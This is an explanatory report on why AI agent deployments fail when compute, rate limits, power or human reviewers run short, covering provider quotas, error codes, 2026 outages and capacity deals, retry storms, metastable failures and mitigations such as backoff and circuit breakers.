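# How AI agent deployments fail when computing, quotas, power or human reviewers run short

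## What an AI agent deployment depends on

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools (such as a command line, a file editor or a web search) and act over many steps with little human input. The organisation that runs the agents, called the operator, may run one or hundreds at a time. It usually rents the model from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI and sends each call over the internet. The operator therefore depends on the provider's hardware, the electricity that powers it, and the usage quota the provider grants. It also depends on people to approve what the agents propose to do and review what they have done. Some shortages only stop the work, but others leave the agents working with fewer checks, which is a problem for AI safety as well as engineering.

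### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows the company's coding agent, Claude Code, through a small job in which an engineer asks it to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts.

The engineer's sentence is a tiny part of the prompt, which is everything the model receives. Claude Code, a program on the engineer's own machine, adds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a day of production traffic from three deployed agents. In one traced session, standing material of this kind made up 99.7% of the first input. The model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers measure and bill usage in tokens. The operator controls this step, including the length of the prompt.

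The agent then sends the prompt to the provider, which runs the model on its own processors using electricity from the local grid. The operator has no way to meter that electricity. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code used about 250 kilowatt-hours. EcoLogits, an existing estimator that counts the text a model writes but not the text it reads, gave about 10. Nobody has checked either method against a meter for prompts this long, so an outsider's estimate of the power an agent uses can be wrong by a factor of 25.

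The model's reply to the first call is a request to run the test suite. Claude Code runs it, three tests fail, and the output goes back to the model with the next call. Unlike the calls to the model, this tool call uses processor time and memory on the operator's machine or in a rented sandbox (an isolated computer where the agent can't harm anything else). If the tool is a web service, a third company controls it. Chang and colleagues ran ten agent applications under controlled conditions and found that in five of them, tools and their environments took at least as much of the elapsed time as the model. One session's sandbox needed 28 gigabytes of memory at its peak.

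An agent may have to pass a permission check before it runs a tool. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes several settings for this check. In manual mode, the engineer must approve file edits and shell commands before they run, which takes the engineer's time and attention. In auto mode, a separate model called an action classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode, so by default the check in those sessions depends mainly on computing capacity, which the provider controls, rather than on the engineer's time. In the coding agent that Chang and colleagues traced, safety checks, detection of agents stuck in loops and similar tasks made only 2,684 model calls in total across 35,037 sessions, so the checks needed little computing in that case.

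The loop then repeats. In the second turn the agent reads two files, in the third it edits one and runs the tests again, and in the fourth it reports that they pass. This small repair takes four model calls if none fails. When a call fails, Claude Code retries it up to ten times, waiting longer after each failure, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*. Programs that instead call the model through Anthropic's standard client library retry twice by default. The operator can change these numbers, but every retry sends the provider another request, and enough retries at once cause a retry storm, a flood of repeated requests that keeps an overloaded service overloaded.

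Last, someone who can judge the code should review the result, and the employer decides how many hours are available for this. Even with more hours, a reviewer would find some mistakes too late to undo them. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so an engineer can undo a bad edit, but it cannot undo what an agent has done to a remote database or a live deployment. The permission check is the only review that happens before those actions take effect.

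### Quotas and capacity

Capacity is the amount of work a provider's hardware can handle at one time. A quota, or rate limit, is the most that one customer may use in a set period, regardless of how much capacity the provider has to spare. A quota does not reserve a share of that capacity, though operators who plan a deployment around their quota can easily assume it does.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets out three quotas for each class of model: requests per minute, input tokens per minute and output tokens per minute. The API, the interface through which programs call the model, refuses a request that exceeds any of them. On the highest standard tier, called Scale, the quotas for most models are at least 10,000 requests, 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a minute. Monthly spending is also capped, at amounts from $500 on the lowest standard tier to $200,000 on Scale. The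 limits apply to a whole organisation, so one team's agents can use up the shared allowance unless an administrator divides it. Anthropic may also enforce a limit over shorter periods, such as by treating 60 requests a minute as one a second, in which case a burst from several agents would exceed it immediately. Anthropic may still manage the limits when a customer buys access through another company, as it does for Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*.

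Anthropic describes all these figures as "maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums". A customer with a quota of 10 million tokens a minute may request up to that much, but the provider has not set hardware aside for it.

Anthropic and OpenAI use separate error codes for a customer reaching its own limits and for an overloaded service. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, the API returns 429 when an organisation has reached a rate limit or spending cap, and 529 when it is temporarily overloaded for all users. A 529 does not count against anyone's quota. OpenAI's *Error codes* lists 429 for a customer's own limits and 503 for overloaded servers.

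A 429 error usually means that the customer has reached their own limit, but not always. Claude Code sometimes reports a short-lived throttle unrelated to the customer's plan. OpenAI returns a 429 labelled "slow_down" when a customer's request rate rises too quickly, which is as much a problem for the provider's servers as for the customer's allowance.

An operator needs to tell a 429 error from a 529 because the remedies differ. A larger quota fixes most 429s but does nothing for a 529, which signals an overload. If the overload is temporary, the operator can wait and retry, or switch to another model, since Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model. Some 429s also clear in seconds, but Anthropic returns the same code when a customer reaches a spending cap. Retrying is then useless, because Anthropic refuses every request until the first day of the next month unless the customer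 obtains a higher limit.

### Why agents are a different load from people in a chat

An agent makes a series of calls for each request, whereas a person using a chat window sends one message, then stops to read the answer and think. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 real sessions from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each request led on average to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. Some requests lead to many more, and Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user.

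The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program must also resend the whole conversation each time, with the latest tool result at the end. If every call adds about the same amount of text, the total sent over a session grows with the square of the number of calls. In the median step that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model took in about 119,000 tokens of old context and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. Chang and colleagues describe a production session in which the model processed 166,721 tokens at the 261st step to produce 151.

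Providers mitigate this with a cache, which stores the model's intermediate work on text it has already processed so that a later call beginning with exactly the same text can reuse it. In Zhu and colleagues' trace, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache, at about a tenth of the normal price, but there were so many that they still made up 59.5% of the total cost. Cached tokens also use hardware resources. When Chang and colleagues served a request with a short context alongside two with very long ones, each token of the short request took 80% longer to produce. One customer's long sessions can therefore slow down another customer's short ones, even when both customers are within their quotas.

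An agent can also start subagents to handle parts of its task, as *How the agent loop works* describes. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) measured a research agent that ran about 20 search-and-summarise operations at the same time in response to one question.

Some agents run around the clock. PromptLayer's *Claude Code* (2025), a software company's blog post, repeats a press report that Anthropic introduced weekly limits after users ran Claude Code continuously. But most of the coding sessions that researchers have measured pause to wait for a person. In Zhu and colleagues' data, these waits took up 92.3% of session time. Sessions left open for days inflate that figure, but it was still 64.3% when the researchers capped each wait at an hour. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern, with some sessions idle overnight. The load that runs all night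 comes from unattended agents, which also get the least human review.

### A fleet of 200 agents

Suppose an operator runs 200 agents, each making 6 model calls a minute with 20,000 input tokens per call. Their demand is

200 × 6 × 20,000 = 24,000,000 input tokens a minute.

One agent accounts for 120,000 of these. A quota of 10 million, which the Scale tier sets for most models, supports 83 agents (10,000,000 ÷ 120,000), and the other 117 get errors. This may happen even while the provider has plenty of idle hardware.

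That calculation assumes that no input tokens come from the cache. Anthropic does not count cached tokens toward its input quota, so caching changes the answer a great deal. The table uses the cache hit rate from Zhu and colleagues' trace and the trace's average of 690 output tokens per Claude step.

| Quota per minute | What 200 agents use | Agents the quota supports |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 requests | 1,200 | 1,666 |
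| 10 million input tokens, nothing cached | 24 million | 83 |
| 10 million input tokens, 95.7% cached | 1.03 million | about 1,900 |
| 2 million output tokens | 0.83 million | 483 |

With a working cache, the fleet stays well within its limits, and as it grew it would reach the output limit first. But the cache expires when agents sit idle, so the fleet can exceed its limits when it restarts after an outage. In the trace from Zhu and colleagues, misses began once a session had been idle for five minutes, and after an hour almost every step missed. If the 200 agents each had that trace's median context of 119,000 tokens and all resumed together after an hour's outage, their first calls alone would carry 23.8 million uncached tokens, more than two minutes' worth of the quota.

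A deployment may reach its spending cap before its token limit. At the list prices for Anthropic's Opus models that Zhu and colleagues used, the mostly cached fleet in the table costs about $39 a minute. Running continuously, it would reach the Scale tier's monthly cap of $200,000 in under four days. The Agent SDK, Anthropic's developer kit for building agents on Claude Code, doesn't limit an agent's turns or spending unless the developer sets a limit, so an operator who hasn't calculated the cost may discover the problem only when requests are rejected with a 429 error.

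### Failing open and failing closed

In a power cut, the electric lock on an office fire exit releases so that people can get out. This is called failing open. A bank vault's lock fails closed, meaning it stays locked. The right choice depends on whether it is worse for the door to be open or shut when nobody can control it.

A permission check on an agent involves the same choice. If the check cannot run, because its model is overloaded or the person who should approve is away, the program can let the action go ahead unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Claude Code's auto mode fails closed when its classifier is overloaded, so the action is not approved and the agent has to try again later. The agent can still read, search and edit inside the working directory, because those actions never pass through the classifier. The developer kit's default mode likewise denies any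 tool that needs approval if the developer has not connected anyone to give it. But failing closed stops work when checks are unavailable, which gives an operator with a deadline a reason to loosen the setting.

People disagree about what goes wrong first when large deployments fail. Some think providers have too little computing capacity for the demand that agents create. Others point to tight coupling, where services depend on each other so closely that one failure spreads even when there is spare capacity. A third group thinks human attention runs out before computing capacity does, because agents produce work faster than people can review it. Whichever is right, safety depends on whether oversight, meaning any check on an agent's actions by a person or an automated system, is the first thing lost when resources run short.

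## The view that deployments break because there is too little computing capacity

Executives who buy and sell computing capacity mostly blame the outages and usage limits of 2026 on a shortage of it. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the Wall Street Journal that she spends much of her time looking for capacity the company can use soon, and that OpenAI is shelving projects because it can't get enough. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, told the newspaper that he had seen no comparable shortage in more than five years in the business. Both comments come from The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, a summary of the newspaper's report. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it similarly told investors that its work depends on "access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", according to Forlini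 (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

On this view, agents use far more tokens than people in a chat, so demand has grown faster than companies can install chips and connect them to electricity. When demand exceeds capacity at busy times, the provider either returns errors or sets usage limits to prevent them. Both should become rarer as companies build more data centres, though perhaps not soon, since analysts at Bank of America expect demand to exceed supply through at least 2029.

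### The shortage in early 2026

The Decoder reports that customers of OpenAI's API used 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March 2026. About 75,000 agents like those in the 200-agent fleet above, each sending 120,000 tokens a minute, would account for all of that increase.

The rent for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the newest generation, also rose 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour, according to the Ornn Compute Price Index. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, had already raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025, and it began requiring three-year contracts from smaller customers, who could previously sign for one year. These prices are probably the best evidence that the shortage was real, because other companies would not pay more for chips just because an AI company blamed a shortage for its own mistakes.

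Anthropic had the most trouble. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion about four months later. Over the 90 days ending 8 April, its API was available 98.95% of the time, compared with the 99.99% typical of established cloud providers. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, said he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept going down. A month later, Ji put the availability of Anthropic's core services at around 99.1% in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

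The gap between these percentages looks small until one converts it into time.

| Availability | Time down in a 30-day month | Time down in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 98.95% | 7.6 hours | 92 hours |
| 99.1% | 6.5 hours | 79 hours |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 5.3 minutes |

How much failed calls disrupt an agent depends on whether they are scattered or clustered. If 1.05% of calls failed independently, a task of 100 calls would finish without an error only 35% of the time (0.9895 to the power of 100), but allowing two retries would cut the chance of losing any given call to about one in a million. Retries help very little when the same 1.05% comes from a two-hour outage, because every retry in the first few minutes also fails. Anthropic's failures came largely from outages.

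User complaints show the same deterioration. Ookla, which runs the complaint-tracking site Downdetector, counted the days on which complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's median. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that four large AI apps had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. The measure is rather unfair to Claude, because hardly anyone complained about it in early 2025. If those months count towards its median, growth in users alone would push later days over the threshold.

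ChatGPT doesn't fit easily with the view that growth explains outages. Its median number of daily complaints fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026, while OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and fast growth in Codex. OpenAI may have bought more capacity in advance, which would be consistent with the shortage view, or it may have run its systems better, but complaint counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

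### Usage limits as rationing

A provider that expects to run short can decide in advance who goes without. Anthropic had long capped what subscribers could use in any five-hour window. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026) describes how, in late March 2026, it tightened the limits on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time. For a while it also offered double usage outside busy hours. Ji calls the five-hour and peak-hour caps rationing, and the timing supports her. Chip time that goes unused at night can't be saved for the next morning, so a company short of capacity at 10 a.m. gains by moving work to the evening. A company that only wanted more money from heavy users would have no reason to set tighter limits at particular hours.

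Other companies did much the same that spring. On 10 April, GitHub announced new limits for Copilot, its coding assistant, citing rapid growth and intensive use. Windsurf, another coding tool, replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas. OpenAI began to bill businesses for Codex by the token instead of by the message, and closed its video app Sora partly to free chips for coding and business products. These changes push the cost of long agent sessions onto the people who run them, who had been paying about as much as chat users.

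An operator can predict when a peak-hour cap will apply, so moving batch work to the night helps. Whatever causes outages, the shortage view is correct about these caps, which exist because there weren't enough chips at mid-morning.

### Why capacity is slow to add

Kardwell named three bottlenecks, which were long waits for hardware, slow construction and a shortage of electricity. Customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. LongYield estimates that money pledged to data centres takes 18 to 24 months to become working capacity. Anthropic's contracts involve similar delays. According to its May 2026 announcement, an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts includes nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, and a 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom starts to deliver in 2027.

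Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) uses satellite images, permits and company statements to reconstruct the history of a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 2024. Work began that April in a former Electrolux building, and by early September the site had about 100,000 chips and 139 megawatts. This was very fast, and starting with an existing building must have helped. Reaching 340 megawatts took until July 2025. Epoch AI's estimate then drops to 268 megawatts for September and October, when the owner was replacing the chillers with cooling towers and a third substation looked complete but wasn't connected to the building. The estimate returns to 340 in November. If it is right, tens of thousands of chips sat idle for two months because the site lacked the cooling or power to run them.

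Many data-centre developers are planning their own power supplies instead of waiting for the grid. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation that data centres would secure for themselves, about 520 times the power of Colossus 1. Utilities and others are building another 200 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants for the grid, largely because of data centres. Developers will not build everything they have proposed, but they would not be planning power stations on this scale if they expected grid connections on time. A signed contract for capacity is therefore weak evidence that chips will be running on a given date. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under construction and when it would have power. The analyst said that a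 company whose capacity arrives late has to limit usage, turn away new customers for a while, or pay more for scarce capacity elsewhere.

### The lease of Colossus 1

Anthropic took the last of those options. On 6 May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February. The site was already running, so Anthropic gained more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reports that Anthropic would use the chips to answer requests from its Pro and Max subscribers.

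The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits in Claude Code for Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. It also removed the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max and considerably raised the API limits for its Opus models. It announced no change to weekly limits, so a subscriber who used the full doubled allowance could reach the weekly cap sooner than before.

Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic gained chips and relaxed its limits on the same day, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers the deal was meant to do this. This is about as close to an experiment as the shortage view gets. It is good evidence that too little capacity leads to tight limits, but much weaker evidence that it causes outages, which continued after the new chips arrived, including those of 3 September 2026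 that a later section covers.

It is also odd that a whole data centre was available to rent during a shortage. Musk said this was because SpaceX had already moved the training of its own model, Grok, to a newer site, Colossus 2. According to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had run into delays in the connections between Colossus 1 and its other data centres, and mismatches between their chips. On either account, one company had chips it couldn't use well while another was rationing its customers' usage. Industry-wide totals don't show such problems, since a chip relieves a shortage only if it is in the right place and connected to the right machines.

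SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026). PitchBook estimates that an emergency move to other hardware would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) that the price covered about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. If so, Anthropic was paying around $5.30 per chip per hour, well above the April index price for a Blackwell chip, even though many of the chips were older.

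The two companies enlarged the deal several times. By October it covered up to $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which 凤凰网 reports it expected to do in December. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compared the two companies' filings, the October terms bar either side from giving notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. After that, either company can end the lease with 90 days' notice, so a large part of the capacity behind Anthropic's higher limits could be gone by early April or the end of May. An operator who sized a fleet to the limits of May 2026 is relying on that capacity.

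### From October to December 2026

Anthropic describes shortage as a continuing risk in its filing. Forlini reports that the company told investors that "the market for compute is intensely competitive" and that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it and could put their own needs first. Anthropic has begun to lease chips in data centres that partners will build and run for it, so that it depends less on these suppliers.

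An amended filing of 2 November shows that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts in the third quarter, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). The company's spending on computing rose 77% over the previous quarter while revenue rose 47%, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). So demand still exceeded the capacity the company had arranged in advance.

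Some of the longer-term supply may not arrive. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to future computing and infrastructure, but $213.8 billion of that depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, or on contracts that someone can still cancel. Nearly all of the conditional part falls after September 2027. Anthropic warned that "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its partners cannot borrow.

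In November, parts of the market went from shortage to surplus. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" that had appeared within weeks, and the same outlet published *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* in early December. SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, an older Nvidia chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis told its clients about both decisions, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Asked earlier in the month about Anthropic leaving, Musk said SpaceX would be glad to have the capacity back but that he thought the opposite might happen.

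Prices are still too high to conclude that the shortage is over, though this view implies that it will end eventually. Rents have fallen from a very high peak, but they are still above their level in April, when executives were describing an unprecedented crisis. SpaceX is offering the returned H200s at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate of about $6.50. In April, a newer and faster Blackwell chip cost $4.08 an hour. The comparison is rough because one of these figures comes from an index and the others from a single seller and a research firm, but the gap is large.

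Anthropic also has a financial reason not to buy much spare capacity. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the company must pay much of what it has promised its suppliers however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Idle chips would do serious financial harm to a company in that position. Anthropic will therefore probably try to run its hardware close to full even when chips are plentiful, which leaves little room for a surge in demand or a fault.

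### What the providers' incident reports blame

If a shortage of computing capacity causes most outages, the reports that providers publish afterwards should mention it often. Four reports from the first quarter of 2026 give a cause.

| Date | What failed | How long | Cause the provider gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 January | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2 hours, in two incidents | mismatched server configuration, which sent too much traffic to some servers |
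| 14 January | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | about 4 hours | a software deployment that reduced serving capacity |
| 21 January | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86 minutes | too little computing capacity allocated |
| 4 March | several OpenAI models | about 30 minutes | a scheduling system that ran many queued changes at once |

Only the report on 21 January, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026), attributes errors to a shortage. Anthropic wrote that it had *allocated* too little capacity to the model, and its engineers fixed this within 86 minutes that afternoon by adding servers. That is too little time to build a data centre, so the chips must have existed already, either idle or in use elsewhere. Anthropic promised better monitoring so that it would notice such a problem sooner.

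More chips would not have corrected the faults behind the other three incidents. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) traces the errors of 12 and 13 January to a load balancer (the system that spreads requests across servers) that was overloading some servers. Two days later, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026), engineers had to find and reverse one of their own deployments.

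Before the failure of 4 March, according to OpenAI (2026), a circuit breaker (a safeguard that halts an automated process when something looks wrong) had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models. Other automated systems kept adding changes to the queue, based on increasingly outdated information about which servers were doing what. When the circuit breaker released, all the queued changes ran together and took many of the programs that serve the models offline at the same time. Engineers had to reassign the hardware by hand.

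So one report in four attributes the failure to a shortage. That incident accounts for 86 minutes out of just under eight hours, or about 18%. These are small numbers from a single quarter, and nobody seems to have published a proper count of causes across providers. Ookla counted days of disruption without assigning a cause to each. The three January reports also explain only part of Anthropic's poor record. Its availability of 98.95% over 90 days means it was down for 22.7 hours, and the January incidents add up to about 7.4 hours even if counted as total outages, which they weren't. The Wall Street Journal dated the worst run of failures from mid-February, and shortage may have played a larger part in those.

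People have wrongly blamed a shortage at least once. When Claude Code's answers got worse in the spring of 2026, users suspected that Anthropic was saving on computing. Fortune (2026) reports that the company eventually traced the decline to three engineering mistakes, though the admission seemed likely to feed speculation about a shortage. Providers write these accounts themselves, and outsiders have no good way to check them.

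A defender of the shortage view has a good reply to the incident reports, which is that faults do far less damage when there is capacity to spare. Take a provider with 100 servers and a bad deployment that disables 20 of them. If customers need 60 servers' worth of work, nobody notices. If they need 95, the remaining 80 can serve only 84% of requests, and the rest fail and come back as retries. Service also degrades before the hardware is completely full. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average time to get an answer is

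time without a queue ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use),

which is twice the normal time at 50% load, five times at 80% and twenty times at 95%. Real providers spread work over many servers and do better than this, but the curve bends the same way. A "configuration" outage in January 2026 may therefore have been a shortage outage as well, in the sense that the same mistake a year earlier would have passed unnoticed. The reports don't give the load at the time, so nobody outside the companies can tell how often this was so.

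But the shortage is also partly a choice, because providers decide how much spare capacity to hold, and Anthropic had other uses for its chips. According to Kahn, in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion, about 80% of the total, on computing for research and development of future models. A modest shift towards customers would have added a lot of spare capacity. Anthropic would say, reasonably, that a company that underfunds its next model will soon lose its customers, and hardware set up for training can't always switch to answering requests at short notice. Still, an operator whose agents stop at 10 a.m. is affected by the provider's priorities as well as a lack of chips, and providers will face the same choice however many data centres the industry builds.

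The shortage view is most useful to operators for understanding limits and prices. It explains why quotas tightened in March and loosened in May, and it gives operators good reason to expect further changes when the SpaceX leases come up for notice in 2027. It is less useful for understanding events like the one on 4 March, when OpenAI's own automation took hardware out of service. More chips might not have helped, because the same queue of outdated changes could have taken the extra ones offline too.

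## The view that tight coupling breaks deployments even when capacity is ample

Online services are distributed systems, made up of many programs that wait for each other, retry failed requests and share common limits. Engineers who build these systems tend to blame such dependencies for large outages. In their view, a small fault grows as it spreads from program to program, so a provider can fail no matter how many chips it owns. OpenAI's failure on 4 March fits this description well.

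An agent that needs several services at once will be down for longer than any one of them, even when faults don't spread between them. Suppose an agent needs five services (a model, a code host, a sandbox, a database and a login service) and each works 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, all five work together 0.995^5 = 97.5% of the time. In a 30-day month, each service is down for 3.6 hours, but the agent loses about 18 hours, even if all five services have capacity to spare.

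### Overloads that outlast their cause

Coupling does more harm when a failure sustains itself. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave the name "metastable failure" to an overload that continues after its trigger is gone. Its examples come from outages at Facebook.

For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache in front of it answers 90% of them from memory. If the cache empties, all 3,000 requests reach the database, which is ten times what it can handle. Its answers arrive after the requesting programs have timed out, so the programs never store them in the cache. The cache therefore stays empty and the database stays overloaded, even after engineers repair whatever emptied the cache.

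Agents depend on a similar cache. The hit rate in Zhu and colleagues' trace was 95.7%, so a provider that lost the cache at that rate would have to process about 23 times as many tokens from scratch (1 ÷ 0.043). Whether its servers would then get stuck depends on how they handle work that customers have stopped waiting for.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures. They found 22 at 11 organisations, including one they studied inside Twitter. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the previous decade were metastable. Engineers' errors, such as a bad configuration or a buggy release, set off about 45% of the published cases, and surges in load set off about 35%. Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and one at IBM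 lasted over three days. The researchers describe metastable failures as fairly rare, but they searched specifically for them, so the survey can't show what share of all outages are metastable.

The researchers also produced such failures on purpose. In one experiment, a client sent about 6,200 requests a second to a three-server database, gave up on any request after 3 seconds, and retried it up to four times. They then briefly took away most of the main server's processor time.

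| Processor time removed | For how long | Requests a second beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | recovered |

In the run that failed, the client's attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell by 90%, to 600. The database had regained its full processor capacity by then, but it still had not recovered when the run ended several minutes later. One extra second of trouble turned a brief slowdown into an outage that would not end by itself, which helps explain why engineers find these failures so hard to predict.

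Brooker (2021), an engineer who writes about distributed systems, welcomed Bronson and colleagues' idea but thought they had overstated its novelty, since people in control systems, health care and operations research know such problems well. Such failures may also be getting easier to predict. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combined queueing models with simulations to work out when a simple service becomes vulnerable.

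### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose each attempt at a request fails with probability p, and the program retries up to r times. The first attempt always happens, the second happens with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of attempts is therefore

1 + p + p² + … + p^r = (1 − p^(r+1)) ÷ (1 − p).

The table uses the defaults of Anthropic's client library (two retries) and Claude Code (ten).

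| Chance that an attempt fails | Expected attempts, up to 2 retries | Expected attempts, up to 10 retries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 3 | 11 |

Retries add almost no load on a normal day, but they add the most when the provider has the least spare capacity. The formula also treats p as fixed, whereas in an overload the extra attempts raise p, which leads to more attempts.

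Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. An agent's program may call a gateway (software that passes requests to model providers or other services), which calls a service, which calls a database. If each of the three callers makes one attempt and up to three retries, a single request can reach the database 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times, even though three retries would look moderate to each team that chose them. An agent can add another layer, because the model may respond to an error message by running the same tool again.

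Huang and colleagues derive a level of load below which a service always recovers once the original trouble has passed:

safe load = normal capacity ÷ largest possible amplification.

If clients retry at most twice, they can triple the work, so the safe load is a third of capacity. With ten retries, the safe load is an eleventh of capacity, or about 9%. A service above the safe load is vulnerable, though it may run for years without failing. No company would leave 91% of its expensive chips idle to guarantee recovery, so providers whose customers retry up to ten times probably spend nearly all their time in the vulnerable range.

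That calculation assumes a failed attempt takes as much server work as a successful one. This is roughly true when a request times out after the server has done the work. The calculation is far too pessimistic when the server rejects a request immediately, as with a provider's 429 or 529 error, because a rejection takes very little work.

Agents also differ from most web traffic because an agent waiting for a reply from the model usually sends nothing else. The wait between retries therefore determines whether a failing fleet puts more or less load on the provider than a working one. The fleet of 200 agents described earlier normally makes 1,200 calls a minute. If every call fails immediately and each agent retries every two seconds, the fleet makes 6,000 calls a minute. If each agent waits 30 seconds between attempts, it makes only 400.

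### Backoff, circuit breakers and admission control

Engineers have standard ways to prevent retry storms. Exponential backoff doubles the wait after each failure, for instance from 1 second to 2, 4 and 8. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait. Without jitter, 200 agents whose calls fail at the same moment will all retry one second later, and again two seconds after that.

A circuit breaker stops sending requests to a service that is failing. In one version built for agents, the breaker opens when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed. It then refuses all requests for 10 seconds before letting a single test request through. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes. Admission control limits how many requests can be in progress at once and queues the rest. A server can also shed load, refusing some of its work so it can finish the rest. Engineers used load shedding to end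 over half of the failures that Huang and colleagues studied.

These safeguards are extra links in the system, and engineers sometimes get them wrong. In June 2014, part of Amazon's SimpleDB database lost contact with an overloaded internal service. Its storage servers retried several times and then took themselves out of use. Engineers decided that the servers had stopped retrying too early and set them to continue. The following year, during a similar failure in DynamoDB, another Amazon database, the storage servers kept retrying, which prolonged the overload. At Spotify, engineers responded to a retry storm by logging more detail about each failed request. The extra logging made every retry use more resources, which made the next storm worse.

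### Experiments with fleets of agents

Agents that share an account can cause each other to fail. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 15 April 2026 the researchers started 11 Claude Code agents at once, all using one API key through one network proxy. Three failed because of dropped connections or a gateway error, each after using about 45,000 tokens, and the other eight finished. The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if they had started the agents five seconds apart, which is plausible but only a guess.

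They then built HiveMind, a program that sits between the agents and the provider. It uses admission control, a circuit breaker and retries with jittered backoff, and slows the agents down as they approach a quota. To test it, they wrote a simulated API and simulated agents, each of which makes a series of calls and terminates at the first error it can't recover from.

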